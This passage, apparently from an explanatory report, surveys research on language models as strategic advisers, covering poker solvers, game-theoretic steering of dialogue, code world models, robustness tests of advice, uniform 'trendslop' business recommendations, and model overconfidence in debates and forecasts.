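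Researchers later used Cicero to build an advisor for human Diplomacy players, but Cicero's planner works only for Diplomacy. Meta also trained Cicero on records of more than 125,000 games, and most negotiations leave no comparable set of records.

### A solver computes and the model explains

Poker players can already buy solvers that come close to equilibrium play. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) uses one as the opponent for language models. Each model plays 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and the score adjusts for luck. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest model in the benchmark's tests, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folded every hand would lose at most 75.

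*PokerSkill* (2026) reports that the same opponent beats Slumbot, the champion of a 2018 computer poker competition, by about 19 big blinds per 100 hands. By this measure, GPT-5.3 plays about as well as Slumbot. The paper also reports expert-level play without a solver, and its tests include newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the gap may have narrowed.

A solver's output is hard to learn from. It lists how often to take each action with each hand, but does not say why two similar hands call for different play. Wang and colleagues turned such lists into short rules as follows:

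1. They collected a commercial solver's answers to more than 250 million decisions.
2. They fitted a small decision tree to the answers. Each branching point uses at most five numbers, such as the strength of the hand relative to the others that the player could hold, and each end point names one action.
3. For the hand in question, they found a contrasting hand that the solver plays differently in the same public situation, and located the branch where the two hands part.
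4. They put the difference into words.
5. A language model read the situation, the hand and the rule, and gave a probability for each action. It did not see the solver's answer for that hand.

The tree produces a mixed strategy by splitting probability at its branches. Suppose the first branching point sends 60% of the probability to an end point marked "call" and 40% to a second branching point, which sends a quarter of that 40% to "call" and the rest to "raise". The tree then calls with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 and raises with probability 0.3.

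A language model's score is the absolute difference between its probability and the solver's for each action, averaged over the actions. If the solver calls 70% of the time, raises 30% and never folds, a model that answers 50% call, 20% raise and 30% fold is off by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, for an average distance of 0.2. Across eight set-ups of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, the average distance from the solver was as follows.

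| The prompt contained | Distance from the solver |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus numerical summaries based on the solver's output | 0.256 |
| The same as the first row, plus the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| The same as the first row, plus the rule from the contrasting hand | 0.100 |

With the rule, the model's most likely action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. The summaries alone made the answers worse, so giving a model more of a solver's numbers is not enough to ground its advice.

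In one example, the shared cards are 8, 6 and 5, and a player holding a 10 and a 9 faces a raise. Only a 7 completes a straight, and the unaided model mostly folds. The solver never folds this hand, but sometimes calls and sometimes raises. It folds a jack and a 4, which also need a 7. If the 7 comes, the 10 and 9 make the best possible straight, while the jack and 4 make one that loses to anyone with a 9. When GPT-5.5 was given the rule drawn from comparing these hands, its answer moved toward the solver's mix of calling and raising.

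The method has drawbacks. The tree simplifies the solver's strategy, and following the tree loses about 0.44% of the pot per decision by the solver's own valuation. The solver must also analyse the hand to find a suitable contrast, so a player who only wants to know what to do could read its answer directly. The rule is more useful to someone who wants to understand the answer, but the readers in these experiments were language models, not people. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models matched the solver at single decisions and do not present the result as a complete poker player.

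When the experiment was repeated with the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the distance fell from 0.174 to 0.105. With the path through the tree alone, it fell to 0.116, so the contrasting hand added less than in poker. The same approach could work for other games with a reliable solver. Solvers can also help in training by scoring how exploitable a model's answers are.

As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium answer is safe but may win little against weak opponents.

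### The model writes the game down

Most people who want strategic advice can describe their situation in words but have no formal game to give a solver. A language model can translate the description into a game. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) does this for conversations about scheduling meetings and trading fruit, and for debates.

In the fruit game, each player has some fruit and values each kind differently. A player chooses a tone from a short list, such as calm, assertive or submissive, and a language model writes a message in that tone. When the conversation ends, a language model reads it and estimates what each player gained. Repeating this for different choices of tone produces a tree with payoffs at its ends. A solver computes an equilibrium for the tree, and the language model then writes its real message in the tone the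 solver selects. In the meeting game, players choose which day to propose instead of a tone, and in the debates they choose whether to appeal to logic, character or emotion.

Gemp and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by following the solver when nobody else did, and how much a player could gain by abandoning the solver's strategy when everybody else followed it. They averaged both measures over 200 generated games.

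| Game | Gain from following the solver | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Each debate scores 0 or 1, so a gain of 0.106 is about one extra win in every ten debates. But the same family of models, Google's PaLM 2, wrote the messages and estimated the payoffs. The table therefore shows that the solver found good strategies for conversations between language models, as scored by a language model. A person might react quite differently to a submissive tone. The models also did not always follow the instruction. In the debates, another model could recognise the intended style of argument in only 75 of 100 messages.

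The solver can choose only from the options it has. Gemp and colleagues tried a version that repeatedly generated new tones and added whichever did best against the current equilibrium. In the fruit game it added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". Such searches take a lot of computation, because a language model must write more text for every branch of the tree.

When the rules are known, a language model can suggest strategies and leave the scoring to a simulator. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model. In one of the games, Colonel Blotto, two players divide their troops among battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a field wins it. On its own, the model slightly favoured 13 of the 45 possible divisions, and 12 of those were easy to beat. Its two favourites each left two fields empty and could never do better than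 a draw.

Kempinski and colleagues then had the model suggest replies to an opponent's likely strategy, scored the replies in simulated games, and repeated the process. They compared three ways of choosing the opponent for the next round:

- The opponent can be the strategy from the previous round. This tends to go in circles, as a player of rock-paper-scissors would by answering rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock.
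- The opponent can be an equal mixture of the strategies from all earlier rounds, which makes circling less likely.
- The opponent can be an equilibrium of a smaller game that allows only the strategies found so far.

The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies, where lower is better.

| Game | Previous round | Mixture of earlier rounds | Equilibrium of strategies found |
|---|---|---|---|
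| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordering players for a tennis match | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

A win in Colonel Blotto is worth 1, so an exploitability of 1 means an opponent who knows the strategy can win every time. No method was best in all three games. The unaided model was also hard to exploit in Colonel Blotto because it chose almost at random, but it did worse than the refined strategies in direct play.

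Kempinski and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of the equilibrium method eventually finds a true equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting each strategy, because the collection of strategies eventually includes all of them. A program that made suggestions at random would meet the same condition, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model's suggestions, which can affect only the speed of the search.

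A language model can also write the simulator. For *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave a model the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of a few randomly played games, and the model wrote a Python program that simulated the game. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program needs functions that list the legal actions, apply an action, identify whose turn it is, show each player what they are allowed to see, and calculate the final payoffs.

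Lehrach and colleagues tested the program against the recorded games. If the program crashed or predicted a wrong result, the model received the error message and tried again. Once the program passed or the model reached its limit on corrections, an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search used the program to choose moves. This algorithm tries many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The language model therefore had to describe the game well but did not have to play it well. The researchers tested this approach on ten games, including four they had invented, and it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, in nine of them.

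In card games, the search also needs an estimate of the hidden cards. The language model wrote another function that proposes hidden cards consistent with what the player has seen. Tests can check whether a proposal is possible, but not whether the function proposes each possibility with the right probability. If an opponent who bets heavily usually has a strong hand, a function that proposes weak hands as often as strong ones can pass every test and still lead to bad advice.

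### A correct solution to the wrong game

Even a perfect solver gives bad advice if the model records the wrong payoffs. Suppose two fishing fleets have agreed on a quota. Each gets 4 if both keep to it and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that fleet gets x and the other gets 0.

| | Other fleet keeps the quota | Other fleet breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Your fleet keeps the quota | 4, 4 | 0, x |
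| Your fleet breaks it | x, 0 | 2, 2 |

If x is 3, both fleets keeping the quota is an equilibrium, because a fleet that broke it alone would drop from 4 to 3. Both breaking it is also an equilibrium, but it leaves both worse off. Suppose the model records x as 5 instead, perhaps because it includes the extra fish but leaves out the other fleet's retaliation next season. Then a fleet does better by breaking the quota whatever the other fleet does, so a correct solver recommends breaking it. A fleet that follows this advice while the other keeps the quota gets 3 instead of 4. If both fleets follow it, each gets 2.

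The solver's calculation does not reveal the mistake in the model's description. Testing the description against real play can help, but it can miss a rule that rarely matters in the test games. Aguilar Martín (2026) created such a case in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* by adding a tiebreak to a small board game. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones, so a program without this rule could pass every test on a sample of random games. The program correctly predicted more than 98% of the positions in its own planning, yet it won only 40.4% of 4,800 games against an opponent with the full rules. Two players with the full rules split their games almost evenly.

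Aguilar Martín describes the risk with a formula:

expected harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that the rule matters in a random game, N is the number of test games, and the cost in this case is 0.091, or about nine fewer wins per hundred games. With r = 2.5% and 20 test games, the tests miss the rule 60% of the time, for an expected harm of 0.055. A hundred test games reduce this to 0.007. If the rule mattered in only one random game in a thousand, a hundred test games would still miss it 90% of the time. The formula also assumes that the model corrects any mistake the tests reveal.

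In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the GPT-5.4 models correctly wrote down the rules they were given, but none of them worked out a rule missing from the description, even from examples chosen to show it. Adding the rule to the description worked better. It is therefore safer for somebody asking for advice to state a missing fact than to expect the model to infer it from past cases.

The choice of test games matters as well as their number. In another game, Aguilar Martín built a program with a faulty function for inferring hidden information. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault, because the planner reached the part of the game where the function was wrong.

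The fleets have no program that can check the model's payoffs against the true ones, but they can still work out how wrong a number would have to be to change the advice. Keeping the quota stops being an equilibrium once x rises above 4, so whether x is above or below 4 matters much more than whether it is 2.9 or 3.1. Each fleet also needs to estimate the chance, p, that the other will keep the quota. If x is 3, keeping the quota yields 4p on average and breaking it yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so keeping it is better only if p is above two-thirds.

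## Testing whether advice holds when the wording or the situation changes

A user without a solver can still test a model's advice by changing the question and comparing the answers. Good advice stays the same when only the wording changes, changes when relevant facts change, and leaves an opponent little to exploit. The fishing quota illustrates the first two tests. Suppose a fleet gets a payoff of 3 if it breaks the quota while the other fleet keeps it, and there is an 80% chance that the other fleet will keep it.

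| Change to the question | Keeping pays on average | Breaking pays on average | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.8 | Keep |
| Rename the actions X and Y, or list breaking first | 3.2 | 2.8 | Keep |
| Multiply every payoff by 10 | 32 | 28 | Keep |
| Lower the chance that the other fleet keeps the quota to 50% | 2 | 2.5 | Break |
| Raise the payoff for breaking it alone to 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 | Break |

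### Changing the names, the order and the format

In a relabelling test, researchers rename the actions, ask again and translate the answer back into the original names. Sobotka and colleagues swapped the letters A and B, and also tried replacing them with Z and Y. Their findings about the models' beliefs held up, and only the letter bias depended on the names.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measure how far the advice moves with a formula called total variation distance:

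distance = ½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) is the probability of action a before the change, q(a) is its probability afterwards, and the sum is over all actions. If a model recommends keeping the quota 80% of the time under one set of names and 60% under another, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical advice to 1 for advice with no overlap.

Kingston and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the best of late 2026, in five small two-player games. Relabelling shifted Mistral Nemo's play by an average distance of 0.07, which rose to 0.18 when the prompt also contained a summary and transcript of earlier hands. The longer history therefore made this model more sensitive to names, but the other two models showed no such rise.

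Reordering the options distinguishes a model that prefers a label, picking A wherever it appears, from one that prefers a position, picking whatever comes first. Kingston and colleagues found signs of label preference in most of their games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) guards against both biases by labelling the options in each trial with one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, that suggest neither cooperation nor betrayal, and by shuffling the order of the options every round. Someone asking for advice can get part of this protection by asking again with the options in reverse order.

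*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests changes in format by giving a player the same instructions as sentences, as a list and as a table. It also describes the same payoffs in standard game terms, in moral terms and in terms of risk. The moral version is a less clean test, because a player who dislikes exploiting people has a reason to choose differently when the prompt calls an action exploitation.

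### Changing the size of the numbers

Multiplying every payoff by a positive number a and adding a number b turns an average payoff of E into aE + b. The action with the highest average payoff stays the same, so the best responses and equilibria do too. This holds only if the payoffs include everything the player cares about. A person may reasonably take a gamble over $3 and refuse the same gamble over $30,000, because losing $30,000 hurts more than 10,000 times as much as losing $3.

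*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respect this rule in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a player always does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The prompts described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, in five languages. Each model played 200 games at each multiplier.

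| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Some gap between the lowest and highest rates would appear by chance. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. Even for Claude, whose rate changed least, shuffling very rarely produced a gap as large as the real one.

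The models moved in different directions. Grok mostly betrayed at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the numbers grew. The average over the five models moved by only 15 percentage points, but three of the models each moved by more than that, so an average can make individual models look steadier than they are.

The biggest changes came at scales where the penalties were fractions. Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish, and at scales where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written, so the models may have had trouble with decimals rather than with small stakes. The story and the personality also stayed the same while the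 penalties changed, and a player who cares about them could have a reason to behave differently at different scales. Neither explanation makes the advice more dependable for someone who changes the units from dollars to thousands of dollars.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, with three older models and three scales. As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large less so. In the Vietnamese version with small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them, which suggests that it had misread the task.

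### Asking the same question again

A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt, because it draws its words at random. A few repetitions may not reveal this. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, ten repetitions will all agree 35% of the time (0.9^10), and thirty will all agree 4% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation, but it also hides how close the model was to giving a different answer.

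A model's answers should sometimes vary. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that chooses the moves itself should vary them, but one that recommends a mixed strategy in words should give the same probabilities each time.

Repetition also matters within one long interaction. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) tested whether messages between players make their choices steadier. Four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The researchers described the game in six ways, including as a business matter, a team task and international relations, and ran 100 games for each combination of model and description. In half of the conditions, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before every choice. Sending a message carried no penalty in the game, and players were not bound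 by what they wrote.

Lore and Heydari calculated the share of players who cooperated in each round, then measured how far these shares differed from a smooth curve. Messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of 24 combinations, but made little difference to models that were already steady. In the business version, Qwen 2.5's cooperation rate typically differed from the curve by 41 percentage points without messages and by less than half a point with them.

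Qwen and Granite 3.3 still swung widely at a temperature of 0, so random sampling was not the only cause of the instability. Messages removed most or all of these swings, but they made Falcon 3 unstable in a version about social relations where it had been perfectly steady without them. In networks of 50 players, one-word messages sometimes made play less steady than no messages.

A steady cooperation rate doesn't mean that individual players are consistent. If half of the players cooperate in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, the rate stays at 50% even though every player switches actions every round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), a follow-up using the same four models and three additional games, therefore counted how often each player switched. Players switched from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages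 and 18.9% of the time with them. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of 96 comparisons, but messages increased switching in five.

A player who chooses between two actions at random, with a fixed probability p of choosing one of them, switches actions between rounds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Higher switching rates therefore show a pattern of alternation. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen players switched after every round, so someone who consulted that model before each move would usually have received the opposite of its previous advice.

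This lowered payoffs in a game called Harmony, where one action is always better. Two players get 5 each if both choose it and 0 if both choose the other, so players who alternate together average 2.5. Messages raised average payoffs in all four games and made play steadier, though a model can also play a bad strategy steadily. Both studies used small models, and neither shows how much today's best models would gain from messages.

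Another check is to ask a model separately for a prediction and an action, then see whether the two fit. Kingston and colleagues found that 39% to 53% of their models' actions were best responses to the beliefs the models stated. Random choices would have been best responses about 37% of the time. The mismatch may be partly due to the prompts, because the one for beliefs described a perfect opponent and the one for actions did not.

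### Two hospitals and a shortage

A model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question by ignoring the question. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) therefore looks for selective robustness, meaning that a model's choices stay the same when only the presentation changes and move in the expected direction when a relevant fact changes.

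Their experiment put the model in charge of emergency supplies at Hospital A. The manager of Hospital B faced the same choice at the same time, and the prompt gave these payoffs:

| | Hospital B sends its supplies | Hospital B keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A sends its supplies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Hospital A keeps them | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version, a shared regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each had its own local arrangement. Greiche and colleagues decided in advance that the model should send supplies more often under the regional arrangement. They presented each version in four ways (ordinary prose, reworded prose, bullet points and a table), each with five levels of background information. They ran each of the 40 prompts ten times on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off.

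The table shows how wording and arrangement affect the probability of sending supplies, in percentage points. The wording effect is the average difference between ordinary prose and the three other formats, and should be small. The arrangement effect is the probability under the regional arrangement minus the probability under the local one, and should be positive.

| Background added to the prompt | Sol: wording | Sol: arrangement | Terra: wording | Terra: arrangement |
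|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Irrelevant office details | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| The manager's general duties | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| The procedure covering this decision | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| The same procedure, stated as a requirement | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

When irrelevant details were added, Sol became less sensitive to wording but also barely responded to changes in the arrangement. In a test of wording alone, this would have looked like an improvement. Explaining which procedure applied to the decision improved Sol's results on both wording and arrangement.

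Terra still had a serious weakness. When the prompt required it to follow the local procedure, it sent supplies less than 1% of the time in three of the formats but 89.9% of the time in the reworded prose. The two prose versions contained the same facts and differed mainly in clause order. One began with the role's requirements and ended with the decision, while the other mentioned the decision first.

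The experiment does not show that either model gave the right answer. The payoffs were identical under both arrangements, so a manager who cared only about the points in the table would have no reason to treat the two differently. Greiche and colleagues expected a difference on the assumption that institutions create duties beyond those points. Even if the change is in the right direction, a swing from 0% to 100% may be too large. The prompts that explained the procedure also drew more attention to the difference between the arrangements, which may account for some of the improvement. Nobody outside the team checked that the four formats meant the same thing.

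### Fashionable advice for every company

In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina described how language models fail to adapt their advice to the situation, a problem they call "trendslop". They asked models facing business problems to choose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to support workers or to replace them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

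All seven models usually favoured the same options, such as supporting workers over automation and the long term over the short term. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina describes their choices as almost uniform regardless of context. This suggests that the models were not weighing the details of each case. Their preferences often persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for arguments on both sides first. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended both strategies.

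By the standard of the hospital experiment, these models handled changes in wording fairly well but changes in facts badly. A manager who checked the advice by rephrasing the question would have been reassured by its consistency.

It is harder to judge how bad the advice was, because a choice between long-term and short-term growth may have no correct answer. If most companies would benefit from thinking further ahead, a model that always recommends long-term growth is usually right. If the two strategies are about equally good, a fixed preference does little harm to a single company, though it could matter more if its rivals get the same advice. Forcing a choice also rules out answers a good consultant might give, such as combining the two strategies or asking about the company's finances.

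A stronger test would change one decisive fact. For example, one company might have enough cash for six weeks and an otherwise identical one enough for ten years. The first has to bring in money quickly or close, so a model that recommends long-term investment to both has missed an important difference. Uniform answers across many ordinary cases suggest that a model misses such differences, but do not prove it.

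In card games, a solver can show when the right action changes, and so whether uniform advice is justified. The business study has no equivalent. Kingston and colleagues examined 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At a temperature of 0, the model's choice did not depend on the state of the game in 16 of them. In six of the 16, the equilibrium action never changed either, so a constant answer was not a mistake, but in the other ten it did change. In Leduc poker, for instance, Mistral Nemo made the same choice whenever it had the same options, whatever card it held. Raising the temperature to 0.2 reduced the number of constant combinations from 16 to 5.

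Romasanta, Thomas and Levina attribute the preferences to training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and words such as "commoditization" do not. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) similarly argues that the strengths and weaknesses of language models both come from their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. The explanation is plausible, but the simulations did not trace the models' choices to particular texts. The three researchers still see a use for models in suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots, tasks that leave the final choice to a manager.

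### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

A model can also look better at strategy than it is when it is tested on games it saw often in training. The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors appear in many textbooks, so a model can recall their solutions without calculating anything. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, which solved the famous games perfectly. They then gave it two-player zero-sum games with random payoffs and no names or stories, and asked for a mixed strategy for each player.

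They scored each answer by its exploitability, which is the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy, divided by twice the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. A score below 0.10 counted as a success. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. If one player shows heads 60% of the time and the other 50%, the score is 0.05, a success. If the first player instead always shows heads, the score is 0.25, a failure.

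The model had four attempts at each game, and the best one counted. It succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered its success rate in two-action games to 10%. A rule that always picks the single action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72% of those games.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model in two ways, using only games with two or three actions per player. In the first, a solver computed an equilibrium for each game and the model learned to reproduce it. In the second, the model was given no solutions. It proposed eight answers to each game, and training made the less exploitable ones more likely.

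| Method | 2 actions | 3 actions | 5 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on exploitability | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Trained on solver answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |

Training on solver answers and training on exploitability both helped with larger games than the model had trained on, but training on solver answers worked better and more reliably. In games with five actions, three runs of the exploitability training reached success rates of 58%, 40% and 14%. These rates overstate how useful the models would be in practice, because they count the best of four answers, and a user without a solver cannot tell which one is best. When only the first answer counted, the success rate with five actions was 33% after training on solver answers and 21% after training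 on exploitability.

There was a mathematical reason to expect the exploitability score to be useful. If no payoff changes by more than d, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies, before dividing by the range of payoffs, changes by at most 2d. A solver's answer, however, can jump after a tiny change in payoffs. In matching pennies, as long as any money is at stake, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If the stakes fall from a cent to zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver may return "always heads". A model that imitates solver answers has to copy such jumps, whereas a model trained on exploitability gets a score that changes smoothly.

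The advantage did not show up reliably in practice. One model trained on exploitability did better than the competing model on games with a different distribution of payoffs, but not when the researchers repeated the training and used more games.

The trained models also did fairly well on tests of wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, shuffling the actions changed the average score by 0.019 to 0.054, and rescaling or shifting the payoffs changed it by 0.029 to 0.044. These changes are small, though not negligible when success requires a score below 0.10. They also reflect only the quality of the answers, so a model could recommend a different strategy after each shuffle without changing its score, if the strategies were equally hard to exploit.

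With 12 actions per player, both methods almost always failed. To find out why, Nie and colleagues hid a three-action game inside a 12-action one by adding actions that no sensible player would use. The model trained on solver answers succeeded in 95% of these games but in only about 1% of ordinary 12-action games. So it could produce a long answer and discard bad options, but it could not find the right balance among many reasonable ones.

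These results come from one small model. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better on unfamiliar games, as GPT-6 Astra did in the generated card games. The test is still useful for any model, because a model may succeed at a famous game through recall.

### What no score can certify

Low exploitability is a meaningful guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, but not in most situations where people want advice. Adding a third player is enough to make it meaningless. Suppose three people each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, they split $90 and the third gets nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Whatever one player does, the other two can name each other, so every strategy has the same worst case of $0. A score based on the worst case therefore cannot distinguish good advice from bad, even though whom a player names and what they say beforehand matter a great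 deal.

Games in which the players' interests partly overlap pose a different problem. When the payoff for breaking the quota alone is 3, the fishing game has two equilibria, one where both fleets keep the quota and one where both break it. A score that measures how much a fleet could gain by changing only its own strategy is perfect in both. But the fleets earn 4 each when both keep the quota and only 2 each when both break it. Nie and colleagues left games of this kind for future work.

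Comparing a model with a solver also has limits in zero-sum games. A game can have several equilibria, and Kingston and colleagues note that measuring how far a model's play is from one of them penalises equally good actions from the others. This measure also gives no credit for departing from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent.

A model can pass a consistency test by making the same mistake every time. If a model advising a fishing fleet always leaves out the other fleet's retaliation next season, it will recommend breaking the quota whether the prompt is a table or a paragraph and whether the payoffs are in tonnes or kilograms. It may even respond correctly to changes in the other numbers. To find the error, somebody has to know about the retaliation and check whether mentioning it changes the advice.

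## Overconfidence in strategic advice

A model that makes the same mistake every time may also be very sure of it. A common measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the statement proves true and 0 when it proves false, then:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Suppose a model twice tells a seller that it is 90% sure a buyer will accept an offer.

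| Stated chance | What the buyer does | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accepts | 0.01 |
| 90% | Refuses | 0.81 |

The score is the average, 0.41, and lower is better. Forecasting 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Under this rule, exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If buyers accept 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.33.

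A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. If 60% of its advice works and it always gives 60% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but the user cannot tell which advice to follow. A better model might assign 90% confidence to the half of its advice that works 90% of the time and 30% to the half that works 30% of the time, which would improve its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

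ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and saying 25% every time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

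### Two debaters who both expect to win

The benchmark needs an answer key, which strategic questions often lack. In a zero-sum contest, however, researchers can detect overconfidence without deciding who won. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances cannot add up to more than 100%, and over many contests the average chance must be 50%.

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy questions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (May 2025). Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models, and 60 in each of three versions where a model debated a copy of itself.

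| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with both sides seeing each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, after the prompt gave the chance as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a chance of winning above 75%. Both figures cannot be right for the same debate, but two well-calibrated debaters can hold such beliefs when they have different information. Two poker players with strong hands may each reasonably expect to win, and each debater rated its closing speech before seeing its opponent's. Over many debates, though, these cases should be balanced by others where both sides expect to lose. The averages are therefore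 stronger evidence of overconfidence, and 83.3% is 33 points above the 50% expected from well-calibrated debaters.

The rise in confidence during the debate is a separate error. An argument that improves one side's chances lowers the other's, so more arguments should not raise average confidence. It rose even when the prompt gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%.

The models' opening confidence did not change significantly when their stated chances were shown to the opponent, so they do not seem to have been bluffing. People also overestimate their chances in debates. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

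The experiment cannot show which debater was wrong in a particular debate. The researchers tried using models as judges, but the judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The ten debaters are also old models by late-2026 standards. Among them, neither size nor extra reasoning was associated with lower overconfidence.

Some newer models are still overconfident when they should admit they do not know. In a test described in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the legal point a court case decided, or abstain if none of the options was correct. When no option was correct, it picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%.

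Models can be underconfident in a contest as well as overconfident. In *The Token Games* (2026), one model sets a puzzle and its opponent tries to solve it, but the setter loses a point if its own solution is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash Preview got 51.2% of its own puzzles wrong, which suggests that it overrated itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly set puzzles that were too easy, and its opponents solved 82% of them.

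### Confidence about a hidden piece

A debater's confidence concerns the final result, but strategic advice also depends on beliefs about what the other side is hiding. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested such beliefs with a variant of chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. This is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer royal status to any other piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. The software records every transfer, so a researcher can check which piece was royal at any moment.

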